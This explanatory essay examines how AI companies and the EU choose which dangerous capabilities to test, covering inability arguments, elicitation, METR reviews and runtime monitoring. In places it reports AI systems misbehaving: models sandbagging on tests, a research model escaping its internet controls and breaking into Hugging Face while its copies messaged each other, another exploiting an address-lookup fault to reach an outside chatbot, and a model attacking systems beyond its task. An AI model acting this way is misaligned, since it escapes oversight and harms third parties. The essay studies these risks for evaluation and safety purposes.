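OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025. It said it dropped the category because the risk did not fit its criteria and many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would rely instead on its ban on political manipulation and on investigating misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi criticised the new version of the framework for downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

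OpenAI's decision depended on what kind of harm the framework was for. A campaign that slowly changes public opinion may do great damage without killing thousands of people or doing its harm all at once. OpenAI did not argue that its models were unpersuasive, so the decision was not a case of under-attribution.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes the subject in another of the company's lists because it defines harm differently. The framework describes how the company meets its obligations under California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold, and it includes "harmful manipulation", such as interference in elections.

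Manipulation is on the list, but this has not led to much testing so far. The document sets out three levels of capability for hacking, weapons and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on who runs them and how many people they reach. But an overseer who relies on monitoring will learn what the model can do only after people have begun to use it.

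### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the EU

Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under this policy, the company publishes long risk reports, in each of which it argues that the danger from its current models is acceptable. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, the August report has three threat models: misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and the production of chemical and biological weapons. According to the post, these are not the only catastrophic risks.

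Hacking is not one of the three, which helps explain why Anthropic's policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. The company tested the model's hacking ability anyway, so anyone who read only the policy would have underestimated what Anthropic was looking for.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), written for Mythos Preview, gives the company's reasons for making misalignment a priority. The potential harm is among the largest it worries about, and becomes at least plausible once models are about as capable as its own research scientists. Working on the problem early also gives the company practice. These criteria are looser than OpenAI's five, which makes it easier to add a threat that nobody can measure well, but harder for an outsider to argue that Anthropic has wrongly left one out.

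Anthropic can also change a threshold without changing the list. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes updated thresholds for automated research and for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In June, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Companies have good reasons to revise a threshold as they learn more, but when they do so while a model is close to it, a reader who sees only the verdict can't tell whether it resulted from the model's abilities or from the revision.

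The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework starts from research into how a model could cause severe harm, then sets the lowest level of ability at which a model could contribute to that harm. It also added harmful manipulation to the capabilities it covers, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

The EU code, published in July 2025, requires every company that signs it to assess the same four risks. Signatories must also follow a structured process for identifying other large-scale risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. When they test a model for a risk, some of the testing must be open-ended so that it can reveal unexpected behaviour.

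| Framework | Listed | What adds or removes an item | Search for unlisted abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Five criteria, reviewed periodically | Research Categories and general risk assessment, but no set search |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3 | Misalignment, automated research, chemical and biological weapons | The company's judgement of size and plausibility of harm | Some tests outside the list, such as hacking |
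| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, and misalignment as an exploratory item | Research on paths to severe harm | Mainly through that research |
| EU code of practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | The code fixes these four, and companies must look for others | Required, including some open-ended testing |

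The lists overlap heavily, probably because the companies consult many of the same experts and read each other's documents. OpenAI acknowledges that its five criteria drew on Meta's framework. Agreement between the lists is therefore weaker evidence that they are complete than it would be if each company had worked independently.

### The inability argument

Until recently, companies mostly justified releasing a model by arguing that it could not do anything catastrophic. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and hacking. An argument of this kind, called an inability argument, has four steps:

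1. The harm requires ability A.
2. Proxy task T is no harder than A, so any system with A could also do T.
3. The system failed T even though the evaluators elicited its performance well.
4. Therefore the system lacks A and cannot cause the harm.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. Each of them can fail.

Anthropic's case for its models up to Opus 4.6 shows that a harm may not require the ability in question. The company argued that if these models had persistently pursued dangerous goals, they would have had to hide them across an enormous number of conversations and tasks. The models lacked the skill to do so, and nobody had seen the warning signs, so Anthropic concluded that they probably had no such goals. But a model that behaved badly only in rare situations would have little to hide, so its inability to keep a long-running secret would offer no protection. Anthropic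 discusses this possibility separately and expects such behaviour to coincide only rarely with a good opportunity for serious harm, but does not rule this out.

The premise about the proxy task can be wrong even when the task seems obviously easier. OpenAI's tests for biological weapons include questions about how to fix laboratory processes that have gone wrong. Failing these questions doesn't establish that a system can't help a novice in the laboratory. Novices in the laboratory trial found YouTube more helpful than any single language model, even though a video can't answer an examiner's questions.

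Companies usually worry more about a proxy that is too easy. OpenAI says some of its tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but that passing them does not show that it has. Until models pass it, an easy proxy is still useful in an inability argument, because a model that fails it is unlikely to manage the real task.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example of poor elicitation. On a test of exploiting one type of software flaw, GPT-4 Turbo first succeeded only 5 percent of the time. Another team gave the same model better tools and a better way of working through the problem, and it succeeded 71 percent of the time on its first attempt and every time when it could try repeatedly. Anyone who had concluded from the first result that the model couldn't exploit such flaws would have been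 badly wrong.

Companies now put more effort into elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it as a common feature of company policies. OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best available tools. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it may also train the model further, as an attacker could.

All this assumes that the model "tried", in Harding and Sharadin's sense. A model that recognises a test may hold back, which evaluators call sandbagging. If a model does this, OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautiously high level of ability. The second option amounts to giving up the inability argument for that model.

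### Why success and failure are not equally informative

Passing a test shows that a model has at least the ability tested, provided it hasn't memorised the answer. Evaluators can't set an upper limit on its ability from a failure, because they don't know how much performance they failed to bring out.

On the item response model's scale, GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 5 to 71 percent is equivalent to a 3.8-point increase in ability. A cautious evaluator who saw only the 5 percent result might have allowed for two points of hidden ability. That would have put the upper bound at a success rate of 28 percent, far below the 71 percent the model could reach.

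Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish upper bounds on a model's abilities, because there is no principled way to know that elicitation is complete. Later training, new tools or a better prompt could always bring out more. They add that a model with partial skill at each component of a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in its prompt. Their argument is logically correct, but some failures are still informative. Nobody seriously thinks that better prompting would let GPT-2, a model from 2019, take over a hospital's network, because it fails at far easier tasks by a margin much larger than any known improvement in elicitation. Failure is the weakest evidence when a model only just fails, and those are the models about which companies have to make difficult decisions.

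In such cases it is better to ask how much a failure should change the evaluator's estimate. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model has ability A. The evaluator is 90 percent confident that the proxy task is no harder than A and, independently, 80 percent confident that the elicitation was good enough. If a model with A passes only when both are true, it has a 72 percent chance of passing. A model without A always fails. A failure should therefore lower the estimate from 30 to about 11 percent.

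Running the same test again would not lower the estimate further, because the same flaw in the test would produce the same failure. A second test with a different proxy and team might lower it. If the second test's flaws are independent of the first's and equally likely, another failure lowers the estimate to 3 percent.

Whether an 11 percent chance that the model has the ability is low enough to leave out safeguards depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing the ability would do 20 times as much damage as adding needless safeguards, the safeguards are worthwhile whenever the chance is above 5 percent. The model's failure on one test would not justify leaving them out, but failure on two independent tests would.

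How much the bounds matter also depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that to prevent misuse, evaluators only need to bring out more of a model's abilities than any attacker could. Evaluators have an advantage if they can test a version without safeguards and train it further, at least until somebody steals or publishes the weights. But a misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no person had managed to bring out, so evaluators would have to find everything it can do.

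### When companies cannot rule an ability out

Some companies add safeguards when they can't show that a model is below a threshold, rather than waiting for evidence that it has crossed one. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did this in 2025, after they could not rule out through testing that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. OpenAI has adopted the same practice and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had.

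OpenAI's Astra model went through this process in less than a month. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It imposed its strictest security on work with the model and kept many training and testing jobs on hold until they met the new standard. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

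OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned that the model's training data might have included the flaws. The company built a new version of the benchmark with 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

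Waiting for this evidence before adding safeguards would have left Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. One case can't show how often the cautious rule is right, since a company learns less about the models it restricts needlessly. But a false alarm here would have caused a delay of a few weeks.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was hedging its inability arguments more than before. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 had made "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment" one of its main claims, supported by the model's limited reliability on complex tasks. The corresponding claim in the August report is only that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The report's stated limitations include that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes and might change suddenly as models grow.

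METR reviewed the August report's argument about misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

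An overseer should not assume this review's conclusion will hold for the next model. If the models are safe because they can't do enough harm, each improvement in capability weakens the reason for confidence. Anthropic had made a related point in April, when it gave less weight to its experience with earlier models because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than Opus 4.6.

The review was also fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

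METR had much more access for its next assessment, on automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both findings can be true because the threshold is supposed to alert the company before the danger is serious. But if the models had crossed it, Anthropic did not get the warning it should have.

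One reason for the disagreement is that the tests had become too easy to measure the limits of what the models could do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post from ai.rud.is, points out that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research were saturated, leaving the company less sure of its own rating. Saturated tests can't show that a model lacks an ability, so Anthropic and METR had to rely on other evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also had most of the evidence that METR found most informative removed from the published version, so readers can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

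### Why measurement is getting harder

On November 20, 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models' time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

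Results like these make the next test hard to build. To measure a time horizon, evaluators need people to do the same tasks as the model, and a 27-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working days. Once models do as well as those people, evaluators have to find more skilled people, longer tasks or work whose quality is a matter of judgement. METR found that models improved on hard-to-score tasks too, but an expert has to assess each result, and experts disagree. Evaluators may now have to use evidence as indirect as staff surveys to infer the upper end of programming ability, which was once the easiest thing to measure in a language model.

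Fast progress also shortens the warning that a test can give. Many frameworks assume that a model will show a milder "precursor" ability before the dangerous one. Suppose an alarm goes off when a model can do tasks a third as long as the dangerous ones. At METR's rate, models will be able to do the dangerous tasks 5.7 months later, which is slightly less than the six months of models that Anthropic's August report covered. Anthropic would not have to wait for the next report, because it also tests each new model as it arrives. But Barnett and Thiergart warn that the gap between the two abilities may be smaller than evaluators expect, or that both may appear together because the same improvement in training produced them. Mythos Preview's exploits came only a month after Anthropic had reported a success rate close to zero for that model's predecessor.

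### Short lists and broad searches

The strongest reason to test only a few capabilities is that shallow testing misses things. Evaluators are much more likely to detect an ability with a hundred attempts than with the ten it would get if they divided those attempts among ten abilities. Testing some abilities takes far more than repeated attempts, such as laboratory trials like the one with novices. A large AI company could afford many of these trials, but there aren't enough biologists and evaluators to run 30 at once.

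A short list also lets developers commit in advance to a response. Under OpenAI's framework, if a model crosses a Critical threshold, the company must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a broad search turns up an ability that no framework covers, nobody has promised to act on it. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview voluntarily, and a company under more commercial pressure might have found reasons not to. Broad searches are also harder to regulate, because it is easier to check whether a company ran four required assessments than whether it looked hard enough for unexpected abilities.

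However, a short list is only as good as its writers' understanding of what AI can do. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model that also learned from genetic data and so noticed biological threats that people had missed, which no expert would have thought to test for. Real incidents also reveal gaps. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing hacking, one of its listed capabilities, a research model got past the controls that kept it off the internet and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Separate copies of the model had used an internal software service to post messages to each other. OpenAI then designed a test that it knew to build only because of the incident. The test tempts a model to attack the systems around its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of cases and Astra in none.

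A company could combine the two approaches by keeping a short list with firm thresholds and reserving part of its testing for a cheap, wide search, with a rule that any surprising success must be investigated in depth. Demand ratings such as ADeLe's could help the company estimate which unlisted tasks a model can do, and so choose which to try. The open-ended testing required by the EU code is a step in this direction, though a company could meet the requirement with very little of it.

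OpenAI has begun to rely more on safeguards that don't require anyone to guess a model's abilities in advance. In August it announced that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, organises safeguards by stage instead of by capability. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), summarises the three stages. During research, OpenAI trains models without internet access and monitors everything they produce. A model then has to pass one safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before the public can use it. OpenAI considers any warnings from internal use when it decides on release.

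Monitoring has already caught behavior that no capability test was designed to find. On September 20, a model in training found a fault in the way its isolated computers looked up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

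Such monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 percent of what the monitored models use, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also depends on its own list, because the monitors check for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These categories are broader than a particular skill, so monitoring is more likely to detect an unsuspected ability. But it can do so only when the model uses that ability, and a company that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor the copies other people run.
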